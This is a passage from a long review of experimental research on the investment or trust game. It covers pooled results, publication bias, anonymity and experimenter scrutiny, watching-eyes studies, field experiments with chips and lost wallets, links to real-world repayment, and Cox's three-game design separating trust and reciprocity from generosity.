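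*Prosocial Behavior and Subjective Insecurity in Violent Contexts*, a field study that also let trustees return money from their endowments, found a similar pattern. Investors sent 46% over five rounds, and trustees returned 64% of the tripled money, or $1.92 for every dollar sent. This rule cannot fully explain the high returns, since trustees in Nairobi could also draw on their endowments but gave back much less. Outside the student laboratory, the same basic game has produced average returns of between 82 cents and almost two dollars per dollar sent, and differences in the multiplier account for only part of the gap.

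### Laboratory and online play

Kovacs and colleagues ran their experiment online and found that investors send money outside the laboratory too. *The effect of financial goal pursuit on trust and trustworthiness*, an online experiment with Chinese college students, also supports this, with shares sent and returned of roughly 40% to 50%. Its players first looked at pictures of luxury goods or landscapes, so it was not a direct replication.

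Such averages cannot isolate the effect of playing online, because people who play at home differ from those who come to a laboratory, and the instructions and payments usually differ too. Players at home may also doubt that their partner exists, which could reduce the amount they send if people send less to simulated partners.

Researchers have designed experiments to separate these influences. Hergueux and Jacquemet (2012), in *Social preferences in the online laboratory*, used a randomised experiment to study the difference between settings. Eckel, Wilson and Youn (2024), in *Eager beavers v. lazy slugs*, compared people who come to the laboratory when invited with those who respond only when they can play online. *In Online and Laboratory We Trust* (2025) compares a standard laboratory, an online game that follows an online meeting, and another online environment. The meeting shows players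 that the others are real, so this design is also relevant to the doubt about partners.

### Newer analyses and missing studies

Since 2011, researchers have pooled investment games mainly to answer narrower questions. *Sex Differences in Trust and Trustworthiness* covers 77 papers and 17,082 participants from 23 countries, and tests the prediction that men are more trusting and women more trustworthy. The six-country and Nairobi data both fit the prediction that men are more trusting. In the six-country data, women sent 0.6 units less than men out of 10.

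*Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game* combines 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants who played with the same partner several times. The partner's rate of repayment had by far the largest influence on how trust developed. Because these experiments allow reputations to form, they are not replications of the one-shot result. They do suggest that senders pay attention to what comes back, as one would expect if sending partly reflects beliefs about the partner.

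Pooled averages can mislead if researchers publish only the results they like, which statisticians call the file-drawer problem. To reduce it, Johnson and Mislin searched for working papers, and about half of the papers they found came from archives of unpublished work or from websites. When the game serves as a control condition, the level of sending also has little influence on which papers appear, because a researcher testing a new treatment can publish whether investors in the ordinary game sent 40% or 60%. However, a researcher whose control group behaved very strangely might suspect a mistake and abandon the study.

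On the rough assumption that all games are the same size, it would take 162 unpublished games with no sending at all, as many as the whole published pool, to lower the average share sent from 50% to 25%. It is implausible that so many went unpublished, and even then investors would be sending a quarter of their money to strangers.

The finding that investing is profitable is much more fragile. If all 137 games with data on returns used tripling, adding 15 unpublished games in which trustees returned nothing would lower the average share returned from 37% to the break-even share of one third. A larger number of unpublished games with less extreme results could also eliminate the profit, as could a modest change in how many of the pooled games used doubling.

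Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, would protect a new estimate of returns from this kind of selection. The one replication in FORRT's atlas dates from 2000, long before economists commonly preregistered studies. A preregistered study would also have to specify the multiplier, the trustee's endowment and the most the trustee may return, since two experiments that differ in these rules can disagree about whether trusting is profitable without either being wrong.

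## Were the players really unobserved?

Repeating the investment game in other laboratories cannot rule out that the players feel observed, because they always know that they are in an experiment and that somebody will study what they do. A trustee may want the researchers to think well of him. He may not believe their promise of anonymity, or something in the room may make him feel watched without his noticing. In each case he still has a reputation to protect, which makes his decision to return money much less puzzling.

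### The experimenter as an audience

Kevin McCabe, one of the designers of the investment game, helped to raise this objection to the ultimatum and dictator games four years before the investment game appeared in print. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1991, published in a journal in 1994), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues pointed out that the players were anonymous only to each other, since the experimenter knew who had done what. A player might wonder whether the researchers would invite him back, which experiments they would choose him for, or whether they thought him greedy. Any of these worries could make a dictator share his money even if he cared nothing for the other person.

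Hoffman and colleagues also suspected that experimenters hint at fairness without meaning to. A researcher who assigns roles by lottery looks fair, and players may feel that they should be fair too. So in some sessions players earned the stronger role by scoring well on a quiz, and the instructions described the game as a sale in which the seller sets the price. In these sessions, only 4% of dictators gave $4 out of $10, and none gave $5. In the ordinary dictator game, about 20% gave $4 or more.

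In the double-blind version, each session had 15 people in one room and 14 in another. One of the 15 acted as monitor and handed each of the others a plain envelope. Twelve envelopes each held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two each held twenty blank slips. Each player took his envelope to the back of the room, opened it inside a large cardboard box, left ten pieces of paper in the envelope and pocketed the other ten. He could leave bills, slips or any mixture. All the envelopes therefore came back equally thick, and a person in the other room who received ten slips could not tell whether the envelope had ever held money.

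Over three sessions, 36 players had money to give. Two thirds gave nothing, and 84% gave $1 or less. Only four gave $3 or more. Two of those split the money equally, and one gave away $9, perhaps because $9 was one of the two examples in the instructions.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people share mainly because of what others may think, and that sharing is a kind of exchange in which the giver receives esteem. If so, truly secret gifts should be rare. They illustrated the idea with the diary of Diamond Jenness, an ethnologist who came across a year's worth of fox skins hanging unguarded in the Arctic. Jenness thought the skins were perfectly safe because, in such a small population, a thief would probably be caught.

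If trustees are like dictators, this counts against the usual reading of the investment game. But the double-blind sessions differed from the ordinary ones in more than secrecy. Their players handled cash, sat in a different room from the recipients and received $5 for turning up instead of $3. The ordinary instructions described the $10 as "provisionally allocated to each pair", which, as Hoffman and colleagues remark, suggests that neither player clearly owns it. In the double-blind sessions, each player received an envelope of money and kept whatever he didn't put back. Players may have given less because the money felt more like their own.

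Secrecy did not eliminate giving either. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) reports that players still shared in about 40% of cases in a later version of the anonymous game, published by Hoffman and others in 1996. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) adds that the players were all undergraduates at the same university, so they may already have felt a sense of fellowship.

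Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012), in *Big experimenter is watching you! Anonymity and prosocial behavior in the laboratory*, set out to change only what the experimenter knew. They made the same change in three of the games economists most often use to measure social preferences, and found no significant effect in any of them. Ernst Fehr has long argued that such preferences are real, so he had a stake in the result. But the study is a better test of scrutiny than the envelope sessions because it holds the rest of the procedure fixed.

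### Why investors and dictators may differ

The objection is weaker still for the investment game, because the 1995 experiment was double-blind. Investors sent 52% of their money when nobody could identify them. The pooled average across 162 games, in many of which the experimenter could see who did what, is 50%. *Trust games* compared double-blind games with the others directly and found no significant difference in behaviour.

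That comparison can at most rule out a large effect, because the share sent varies between games by about 12 percentage points for other reasons. If, say, a quarter of the 162 games were double-blind, researchers would probably miss a difference of two or three points but would almost certainly notice one of ten. The comparison is also between studies, and researchers who use double-blind procedures may differ in other ways from those who don't.

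Investors have less reason than dictators to care whether they are observed. A dictator who keeps everything looks greedy, but an investor who does so may only look cautious. An investor can also hope to profit from sending money, even if the experimenter doesn't know her name. Anonymity might weaken that hope a little if she expects trustees to return less when nobody can identify them.

Trustees' behavior is harder to explain. A trustee is in much the same position as a dictator, because he divides a sum of money and the other player cannot respond. A trustee who keeps everything looks both greedy and ungrateful. If trustees returned money mainly to impress the experimenter, they should return much less in double-blind games. The pooled data show no sign of this, although many trustees in the 1995 experiment did keep nearly everything.

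One possible explanation is that dictators have only a weak reason to give. The recipient has done nothing to earn a share, so small changes in wording or setting can change the dictator's decision. A trustee who has just received $15 because someone took a chance on him may have a stronger reason to give, one that holds even when nobody is watching. Hoffman and colleagues did not test this kind of game.

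### Pictures of eyes

Even a player who believes his choice is secret may react to feeling watched. Some evolutionary psychologists expect this, arguing that our ancestors were usually observed. In 2005 Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler put stylised eyes on the computer screens of people playing an anonymous dictator game. The players knew the eyes could not see them, but they gave more than players whose screens had no eyes.

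Nettle et al. (2013) point out that the eyes in that experiment raised both the average gift and the chance that a player would give anything. In a replication with 118 people, they found only the second effect. The seven dictator experiments with eyes published by then had just 887 participants in total, so chance could easily have affected their results.

Larger analyses have not supported the idea. In *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (2017), Northover, Pedersen and colleagues pooled the available experiments and found no evidence that eyes increase either the average gift or the likelihood that people give anything. According to the British Psychological Society, the analysis of average gifts covered 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, and the analysis of whether people gave anything covered 27 experiments with nearly 20,000.

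Supporters of the effect reply that the meta-analysis pooled the wrong experiments. Oda (2019), in *Is the watching-eye effect a fluke?*, argues that the most important potential source of bias is the number of people around when someone decides. Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, concedes that the effect is fragile and short-lived in economic games, where researchers first reported it, but thinks it may be real in some everyday settings. The meta-analysis left out studies of such settings, including a coffee study Nettle had worked on. Nettle adds that more laboratory replications, which are easy to run, won't settle the matter.

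*Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that images of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%. Perhaps the images remind people of a rule they already accept, such as not dropping litter, and have little effect when there is no clear rule, as in dividing an experimenter's money.

The most relevant experiment for the investment game is one by Ernst Fehr and Frédéric Schneider, which *Reputation reminders* lists among the null results. In 2010 they showed trustees images of eyes and found no effect on how much the trustees returned. Trustees in the same study behaved much better when they could build a real reputation that future partners would see.

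The failure of the eye experiments counts against the claim that trustees return money in a secret game because faint cues trigger a concern for reputation. If a pair of eyes on the screen doesn't make trustees more generous, subtler cues in an ordinary laboratory probably don't explain much of their generosity. People do respond to real observers, as Fehr and Schneider's reputation treatment shows.

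### People who did not know they were in an experiment

In all of these tests, even a player whom nobody can identify knows that researchers have given him money and asked what he wants to do with it. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes how odd this is in a dictator game, where the player has only one decision to make. If he gives nothing, he has come to a laboratory and read some instructions, then done nothing. He may give a little just because giving seems to be the point of the exercise.

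Economists try to avoid this with natural field experiments, which study people in their ordinary lives without their knowledge. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran one in Las Vegas and published it in 2013. One member of their team stood near a bus stop, talking on the phone. Another approached someone waiting there alone, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and offered the person $20 in casino chips that he had no time to cash. The chips made the story plausible because they are worth little to anyone leaving the city.

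Some people just received the chips, while others were also told they could split them with the man on the phone however they liked. None of the 60 people in these two groups gave any away. In a third group, the researchers told participants it was a study, and they did share. In the laboratory, almost two thirds of dictators give something, according to *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016).

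The sample is small, but if even one person in twenty had been inclined to share, there would have been less than a 5% chance that none of the 60 people gave anything. According to AcaWiki's *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*, Winking and Mizer suggest that people may give in the dictator game largely, and possibly completely, because they know they are in an experiment.

However, this does not support the theory that people share to protect their reputation. On the street, two strangers could see what the person did with the chips, so he was less anonymous than most laboratory players, and he still kept them all. Unlike those players, he had no researcher giving him instructions that drew attention to sharing. The Las Vegas result therefore points to the demand effect more than to a fear of looking bad.

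Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, had already reported the opposite result from people who were also unaware that they were in an experiment. Residents of a Dutch city received transparent envelopes of cash that seemed to have reached them by mistake. Stoop treated the decision to keep the money or pass it on as a dictator game, and found a large degree of prosocial behaviour. The Dutch residents were holding money that evidently belonged to someone else, whereas the people in Las Vegas had received a gift, which custom allowed them to keep.

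*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger experiment that used the same kind of situation. Research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, an assistant walked up to the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, museum, police station or similar institution, said he had found the wallet around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it and left. The wallet was a transparent card case with three business cards, a grocery list and a key. Some also contained the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers waited up to 100 days to see whether the employee would email the owner.

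Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate rose with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and did not fall significantly in any. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, Cohn and colleagues also tried wallets with $94.15:

| Money in the wallet | Share reported in the three countries |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
| $94.15 | 72% |

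People who care only about money, or who care about others but less than about themselves, should report fewer wallets as the amount of money inside rises. Cohn and colleagues asked 279 leading academic economists to predict the American results, and on average they expected reporting rates of 69%, 69% and 66% as the amount rose. A sample of 299 members of the public expected a steeper fall, from 73% to 55%.

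Cohn and colleagues then looked for hidden incentives. Employees might fear punishment more when more money was missing, so the researchers checked whether the effect of money depended on other people being present, on security cameras or on the lost-property laws of American states. None of these explained the effect. Employees who reported a wallet weren't keeping the cash either, since more than 98% of the money came back in the wallets that the researchers collected. Survey respondents did not expect a larger reward for returning a larger sum.

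Cohn and colleagues themselves explain the results by two motives, concern for the owner and a reluctance to see oneself as a thief. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is valuable to the owner and useless to anyone else. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, but the key made no clear difference to how much it felt like stealing. People can be reluctant to see themselves as thieves even when nobody is watching, so if Cohn and colleagues are right, reputation cannot fully explain honest behaviour towards strangers.

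The checks on cameras and witnesses concern only the difference that money made, not the overall rate of honesty. An employee at a reception desk may report lost property because it is part of the job, and might worry about a complaint to the manager. Concern for reputation could therefore explain why many of the 40% reported a wallet with no money in it.

Neither the chips nor the wallets reproduce an investment between strangers. The table compares the people who decide whether to share or return money in each case.

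| | Trustee in the 1995 game | Person at the bus stop | Employee with a wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it is an experiment | Yes | No, in two of three groups | No |
| Who can see the decision | Nobody | Two strangers | Perhaps colleagues |
| Whose money it seems to be | His own, under the rules | His own, as a gift | The owner's |
| Did someone take a risk on him? | Yes, the investor | No | Not the owner |
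| Does passing money on create more? | It has already tripled | No | No |
| Result | Returned 30% of the money | Nobody shared | 51% reported a wallet with $13.45 |

Like the employee, a trustee holds money that came from someone who stands to lose, but he has as much right to keep it as the person at the bus stop. Unlike either of them, he has the money because an investor chose to rely on him, and natural experiments with windfalls or lost property cannot measure how much that choice matters. They also provide no evidence about investors, because nobody in them decides whether to risk money on a stranger.

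### Does play predict what people do elsewhere?

Researchers can also leave the game unchanged and check whether players' choices match their behavior outside it. If trustees return money only to please an experimenter, the amount they return should be a poor predictor of how they treat their creditors.

Karlan (2005), in *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions*, ran the game with 794 members of FINCA, a non-profit lender in Ayacucho, Peru. Most of FINCA's clients were poor women with small businesses. Members borrowed in groups of about 30, met every week to make payments, and were responsible for one another's loans. Each player received three coins, together worth about half a day's income or a little more for a poor trader. An investor could send any number of her coins, and the administrator doubled what she sent.

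The players saw who their partners were, although they could not talk to them, and three quarters of the pairs belonged to the same lending group. Because many of the women could not read, each made her choice face to face with the administrator. Even so, the results look similar to those from anonymous games. Investors sent 46% of their coins on average, and 23% of them sent nothing. The money was only doubled, so investors got back about 85 cents for each dollar sent.

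A year later Karlan collected the lender's records. Trustees who had returned more in the game saved more and were more likely to have repaid their loans. A trustee who returned half of what she received, instead of a quarter, was 7.4 percentage points less likely to default and 6.1 points less likely to leave the programme because of default or discipline. About a quarter of all members left for those reasons.

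Fear of their neighbours alone may explain how these women behaved, both in the game and as borrowers. Trustees who lived further from the rest of their lending group returned less, which fits that explanation. But Karlan found that the game predicted repayment no better when the two players belonged to the same group and could expect to meet again. That suggests the game measured something about the trustee herself, though the check is not strong, because only 98 of the 397 pairs came from different groups.

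By contrast, investors who sent more money later saved less with the group and were more likely to leave because of default or discipline. If sending measured trust, the opposite should have happened, since anyone who saved with FINCA was relying on her fellow borrowers to repay. Karlan thinks many investors were gambling. Women who sent coins often said "Voy a jugar", meaning "I am going to play", and women who borrowed as much as they could sent more than those who borrowed cautiously.

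Answers to standard survey questions about trust show the same split. People who said that others were trustworthy, fair and helpful were less likely to default, but they did not save more. The women also played a game in which each privately decided whether to contribute a coin to a common fund. Their choices predicted nothing about their loans.

In *Can We Infer Social Preferences from the Lab?* (2010), Nicole Baran, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared how University of Chicago business students played the investment game with how much they gave to the university. The researchers treated these gifts as repayment for an education. Students who had been more reciprocal as trustees also gave more. The researchers also measured how much each student wanted to appear socially acceptable. This wish affected the gifts, but they found no evidence that it distorted behaviour in the laboratory,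 which is the reverse of what the scrutiny objection predicts.

Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner found a similar link for the dictator game. Some time after an experiment, they sent students misaddressed envelopes of cash, and those who had been generous as dictators were more likely to return them. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of the Las Vegas study that people give in dictator games only because they are in an experiment.

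These studies show that people who return money in the game tend to be reliable elsewhere, but the correlation does not explain why they are honest, because reputation matters in the settings studied. A borrower in Ayacucho has strong selfish reasons to repay, since her group can take her savings and stop her from borrowing again. Donors to a university may enjoy being known as donors.

### Is strong reciprocity an artefact of the laboratory?

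The philosopher Francesco Guala made this distinction a general criticism of research on strong reciprocity, the disposition to reward cooperation and punish defection at a cost to oneself, even when no future gain is possible. His *Reciprocity* (2012) separates two readings of the experiments that he thought economists had confused. He accepts the narrow reading, that experiments measure people's motives under controlled conditions. He argues that evidence is lacking for the wide reading, that experiments reproduce the process that sustains cooperation in the real world.

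Guala's objection concerns costly punishment, in which players pay to reduce the earnings of people who did not contribute to a common project. In many experiments, this keeps contributions high. Guala calls the behaviour real but artefactual, because it appears reliably under laboratory conditions that rarely exist elsewhere. Punishing is often the only way for laboratory players to express disapproval, and the rules usually protect punishers from revenge. In a few experiments that allowed revenge, punished players retaliated for about a quarter of the punishments, and cooperation fell back to the level seen without any punishment. Anonymity therefore makes laboratory players more willing to punish, whereas the scrutiny objection holds that a lack of anonymity makes them more willing to give.

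Guala then turned to anthropology, citing Polly Wiessner's study of 171 episodes of punishment among bushmen in Botswana. Most punishment was verbal. Physical confrontation occurred in only 2% of episodes and never caused serious injury. Colin Turnbull, who lived with the Mbuti of central Congo, described how a hunter named Cephu secretly set his net in front of everyone else's to catch the first animals. The others mocked him, suggested that he leave, and took his meat when he apologised. That evening one of them brought food to his family. Cephu had to submit because everyone was against him, and no individual had to give up much to punish him.

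This criticism largely does not apply to trustees. Guala treats positive reciprocity separately, and notes that positive and negative reciprocity may depend on different mechanisms, so a failure of one would not imply a failure of the other. He also does not rely on the mismatch hypothesis, which holds that players misapply habits that evolved for repeated dealings. He finds it inconclusive, partly because players behave differently when they know a game will be repeated.

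The journal published Guala's article with replies from other researchers. In his response, *Strong reciprocity is real*, Guala (2012) reports that some objected to his reading of the field evidence, while others agreed that there was little evidence for costly punishment. One commentator argued that only natural field experiments could settle the question and that at least one already existed. Guala maintained that the motives behind strong reciprocity are real, but that nobody had shown that uncoordinated costly punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory.

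Field experiments have since partly supported both sides. Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had people break two social norms in the main underground station in Athens, where a bystander would be unlikely to meet the offender again. Some passengers rebuked them, as laboratory results would suggest, but most did not. Passengers also rebuked violations of the better-known norm less often.

Guala's distinction also applies to the investment game. The Peruvian and Chicago results support the narrow reading for trustees, since those who were trustworthy in the game tended to be reliable in other dealings. They do not show that lending between strangers works because enough people are trustworthy. FINCA made its borrowers meet every week, held them responsible for one another's debts and counted their savings as security for the group's loans, so it did not rely on their character alone.

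## Is it trust and repayment, or plain generosity?

Even when players are sure that nobody is watching, generosity or a dislike of unequal payoffs could explain what both the investor and the trustee do. Economists call such motives other-regarding preferences, meaning that a person cares about another's payoff whatever the other has done. Positive reciprocity is repaying a kind act by giving more than one would have given anyway, so to measure it, an experimenter needs to know what the trustee would have given without the kind act.

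The original experiment provides no such measure. Cox complained that economists had nevertheless treated its results as proof of reciprocity, and that theorists were building new models of human motives on that interpretation. He proposed running the investment game alongside two other games, each with one player's decision removed.

### Three games

Cox's players were students at the University of Arizona. He ran the games in November 2000 under a double-blind procedure, with private keys and lettered mailboxes as in the 1995 experiment. Each pair played only one game:

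- **Game A** is the investment game, with the same stakes and rules as in 1995. Thirty-two pairs played it.
- **Game B** is the same, except that the trustee has no decision to make and keeps whatever arrives. The investor can still give money away, and each dollar the trustee gains costs her 33 cents. Thirty pairs played it.
- **Game C** removes the investor's decision. Each of its 32 pairs started with the sums that one pair in game A had held after the investor's choice. If an investor in game A had sent $6, the matching investor in game C simply started with $4 and her trustee with $28. He could then give her any part of the extra $18.

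Games B and C are dictator controls, in which only one side makes a decision. Trustees in game C saw a table showing that the more extra money they received, the less their partner had. Cox did not tell them that these sums came from other investors' choices, because some might then have wanted to reward a kind act by being kind to someone else.

Write s for the amount sent and r for the amount returned, with a letter for the game. The two tests are:

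- investors show trust if s(A) > s(B)
- trustees show positive reciprocity if r(A) > r(C)

Suppose an investor would send $4 in game B, which leaves her with $6 and the trustee with $22. She prefers that outcome to every other one the rules allow. Suppose she would send $7 in game A. If the trustee keeps everything, she finishes with $3 and he with $31, an outcome she could have chosen in game B but didn't. By sending the extra $3 she risks an outcome she likes less, so she must think it reasonably likely that he will return something.

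The same argument applies to trustees. Suppose a trustee has $40 and his partner has nothing. If he returns $6 in game C, he prefers keeping $34 and giving $6 to any other division. If he would return $15 in game A, he chooses a division, $25 and $15, that he rejected in game C. The possible payoffs are the same in both games, so the investor's decision to send him the money must have changed how he ranks them.

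Each participant played only one game, so Cox could not apply these tests to individuals. He compared group averages, which can show that some investors trusted and some trustees reciprocated, but not which ones.

### What Cox found

Investors sent an average of $5.97 in game A and $3.63 in game B. In game A, 26 of the 32 investors sent something, and 13 sent all $10. In game B, 19 of the 30 sent something although they knew nothing could come back, and four sent everything. Three tests of the difference each gave p = 0.010, so chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one experiment in a hundred.

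Trustees returned $4.94 on average in game A and $2.06 in game C, but tests of this difference gave mixed results. Of the three tests, only the comparison of averages is significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.018). A rank-based test, which gives less weight to a few very generous trustees, gives p = 0.061, and a test for any difference between the two sets of returns gives p = 0.219. Cox also detected reciprocity in a regression that accounts for how much each trustee had received (p = 0.034).

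Six trustees in each game received nothing, so they had nothing to return. Of the other 26 in each game, 17 returned something in game A and 13 did in game C, so the investor's decision made a trustee only a little more likely to give money back. The amounts differed more. Trustees who returned anything gave about $9.30 in game A and $5.10 in game C.

The averages allow a rough division of the money:

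- sending: 3.63 / 5.97 = 61% appears even when nothing can come back
- returning: 2.06 / 4.94 = 42% appears even when the investor has done nothing

On these figures, generosity explains about three fifths of what investors sent and two fifths of what trustees returned. Trust and repayment account for the rest. These are shares of the money, so they don't show how motives varied between people. Some investors may have been purely generous and others purely hopeful of a profit, or everyone may have had both motives.

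The samples are also too small to estimate these fractions precisely. Judging from the spread of individual choices, the true gap in sending could plausibly be anywhere from 40 cents to $4.30, and the gap in returns anywhere from 20 cents to $5.50. *Verified Trust* (Brülhart and Usunier, 2008) reports that when Cox ran the three games several times with Arizona students, investors in game B sent between 61% and 97% of what investors in game A sent. At 97%, trust would have added almost nothing. The paper also cites a South African study in which the figure was 81%.

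### When the choice is all or nothing

Cox and Deck applied the same method to a simpler game. Each player starts with $5, and the investor either keeps hers or sends all of it. Money sent is tripled, so the trustee then has $20. He can keep it all or return $7.50, half of the tripled money. Seventeen of 30 investors sent their $5, and four of the 17 trustees returned the $7.50, so investors who sent money got back about $1.80 on average.

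In the control for investors, the trustee kept the $20 whatever happened, and only two of 30 investors sent their money. Almost all the sending in the main game therefore reflects trust, whereas in Cox's experiment generosity seemed to explain most of it. The two findings are compatible because an investor in Cox's game B could give away $3 and keep $7, while a generous investor here had to give up everything she had. Only four of the 30 investors in game B were willing to do that. The share of sending that generosity explains depends on the size of gift the rules allow.

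A control this strict works only if almost no one gives. EconPort's *Dictator Controls for Trust Game* explains that if many investors had handed over their $5 for nothing, Cox and Deck would have needed another control, in which sending always gives the investor $7.50 and the trustee $12.50. Some investors might be happy whether they got back nothing or $7.50, in which case sending would involve no trust.

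These trustees behaved differently from Cox's. In their control, where the investor had no decision to make, a third of the 30 trustees returned the $7.50, compared with just under a quarter of the trustees to whom an investor had chosen to send money. The difference is not significant, and reciprocity would predict the opposite pattern.

The lack of intermediate options may explain some of this. In Cox's game C, none of the 13 trustees who held $30 more than their own endowment gave away half of that extra money. A third of Cox and Deck's trustees gave half when their only other choice was to give nothing. Trustees who had received money from a willing investor behaved much more alike in the two experiments. Four of the 13 who received $30 in game A returned at least half, as did four of the 17 in the all-or-nothing game.

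Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith had earlier reported that 75% of trustees cooperated in the same all-or-nothing game. Their stakes were twice as high as Cox and Deck's, their experimenters could see who did what, and they ran sessions of exactly six pairs. Cox and Deck used the double-blind procedure with seven to ten pairs per session. They got the same high rate of cooperation when they followed McCabe and Smith's procedure. But when they doubled the stakes in their own double-blind game, still only four of 14 trustees returned money. They also ran the trustee control under McCabe and Smith's procedure, and again a third of trustees returned money.

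Trustees showed clear reciprocity when the experimenter could identify them (p = 0.015) and none when he could not. Cox and Deck concluded that people have not fully internalised a norm of repayment, and that the experimenter's knowledge of their choices enforces it. McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Smith found something similar in a related game, where 65% of trustees returned money that the investor had chosen to send, compared with 33% in the control.

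If Cox and Deck are right, players' desire to look good to the experimenter affects repayment more than the pooled comparison of double-blind and ordinary games suggested. But their comparison changed the size of the group as well as the secrecy, and its double-blind condition had 31 trustees across the two levels of stakes. Cox had also found weak evidence of reciprocity under double-blind conditions.

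### Online replications

Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, ran Cox's three games on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small jobs for small payments. They used the same number of pairs as Cox but gave players $1 instead of $10. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity: A Replication*, recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds volunteers for research. Both teams confirmed the finding about investors but not the one about trustees.

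| | Sent when the trustee can return money | Sent when he cannot | Returned after the investor's choice | Returned when she had no choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, $10 | $5.97 | $3.63 | $4.94 | $2.06 |
| Cox and Deck, $5, all or nothing | 57% of investors | 7% of investors | 24% of trustees | 33% of trustees |
| Mayo and colleagues, $1 | $0.62 | $0.36 | $0.63 | $0.54 |
| Drucker and colleagues | More | Less | No significant difference | No significant difference |

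The investors on Mechanical Turk behaved much like the Arizona students. In game B they sent 58% as much as investors did in game A, compared with 61% in Arizona. Trustees returned 9 cents more in game A than in game C, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of the three tests.

This failure came from a rise in unprompted generosity, which made repayment seem to vanish. In the control, trustees gave 29% of the money to a partner who had done nothing for them, compared with 12% in Arizona. In game A, they returned 34% of the tripled money, somewhat more than the 28% in Arizona.

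Mayo and colleagues checked whether playing online could explain their result. About half of those who started dropped out, compared with almost nobody in a laboratory, but they left at similar points in games B and C, and game B had replicated. Adjusting for how well players understood the instructions made no difference. Adjusting also for how long trustees had waited and how quickly they decided produced weak signs of reciprocity (p = 0.086 and then 0.070), but repeated adjustments often produce results at that level by chance.

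The sample was also too small to rule out Cox's result. Cox found that trustees returned $2.88 more in game A than in game C, which corresponds to 29 cents in a game with $1 endowments. The Mechanical Turk data are compatible with trustees returning anywhere from about 20 cents less to 37 cents more in game A. Even if Cox's estimate were right, an experiment with 32 pairs in each game would miss the effect about three times in ten. One failure to find the effect is therefore weak evidence against reciprocity, but failures in both online experiments and in Cox and Deck's double-blind game are harder to attribute to chance.

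Mayo and colleagues changed the stakes and the setting together, so we can't tell from their study which one mattered. Mayo (2023), in *Revisiting Trust and Reciprocity*, registered a plan to separate the two effects by running one replication in person and another online, both with $1 endowments. The registry lists no results. The plan also kept Cox's group sizes, so the replications would have the same limited ability to detect a difference between trustees.

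Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, added the strategy method to Cox's procedure, so players said in advance what they would do in every situation that could arise. Trustees in the three games face very different degrees of inequality. If the investor sent $2, the trustee holds $16 and she holds $8, but if she sent everything, he holds $40 and she has nothing. A trustee who dislikes inequality will give more in the second case, whether or not anyone chose to send him money. With answers for each case, Di Bartolomeo and Papa could compare trustees who faced the same gap, and they found evidence of reciprocity once they took the gap into account.

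An overall average may also hide reciprocity because small transfers can offend. A trustee who receives $6 in game A knows that the investor kept $8, while a trustee with the same sum in game C has nobody to resent. In three of Cox's matched cases, all with transfers of $4 or less, the trustee in game C returned more than the one in game A. Similarly, Gary Charness found that workers in a laboratory labour market put in slightly more effort on average when a random draw or an outsider set their wage than when the employer did, because they punished employers who had chosen low wages. If trustees reward large transfers and resent small ones, the difference between the averages in games A and C will understate how strongly they respond to the investor's choice.

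### Rich and poor trustees

In *Does the trust game measure trust?*, Brülhart and Usunier (2012) ran only the investment game, with first-year students at the University of Lausanne. Investors had 10 Swiss francs for each trustee. Trustees started with 0, 10 or 20 francs, and the investor knew which. An investor who mainly wants to help should send more to a poor trustee, while one who mainly hopes for a return has no reason to favour poor trustees and may even prefer a rich one, who can afford to repay.

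Investors sent 7.04 francs on average, and the trustee's wealth made almost no difference. A trustee with 20 francs received an estimated 0.2 francs more than one with nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fifty of the investors faced a poor trustee and a rich one at the same time, which should have made the contrast hard to miss, but they gave the rich one only 0.06 francs more. Brülhart and Usunier concluded that altruism is not the dominant motive for sending money.

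This does not contradict the generosity that Cox observed in game B. Brülhart and Usunier define altruism as concern for the other person's payoff, but some people may give because they enjoy giving, whoever receives the money. Such people would treat rich and poor trustees alike. In the 2008 version of their study, Brülhart and Usunier count this enjoyment as part of the random variation in people's choices, whereas in Cox's game B it shows up as generosity.

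Altruism could also go unnoticed if investors expect rich trustees to repay more. They would then have a selfish reason to favour the rich and a generous reason to favour the poor, and the two may cancel out. In the 2008 version, Brülhart and Usunier therefore asked investors how much they expected to get back. These expectations hardly predicted how much investors sent. The relationship became significant only after Brülhart and Usunier dropped five answers in which investors expected to receive more than three times what they had sent.

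Trustees in Lausanne could return their own money as well, so Brülhart and Usunier went too far in considering such answers incompatible with any theory of behaviour. If an investor sends 2 francs to a trustee who has 20, the trustee then holds 26 francs and she holds 8. To equalise their payoffs, he would have to give her 9 francs, four and a half times what she sent. They report, however, that the results held when they set the cut-off higher for richer trustees.

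With the five answers removed, an investor who expected a 50% profit sent about half a franc more than one who expected only to break even. That effect is small compared with the average of seven francs sent, though careless answers about expectations would make it look smaller than it is. Investors who faced two trustees showed a borderline significant preference for the poor one once the analysis accounted for expectations, but expected returns had about twice as strong an influence. Brülhart and Usunier therefore treat altruism as a secondary motive.

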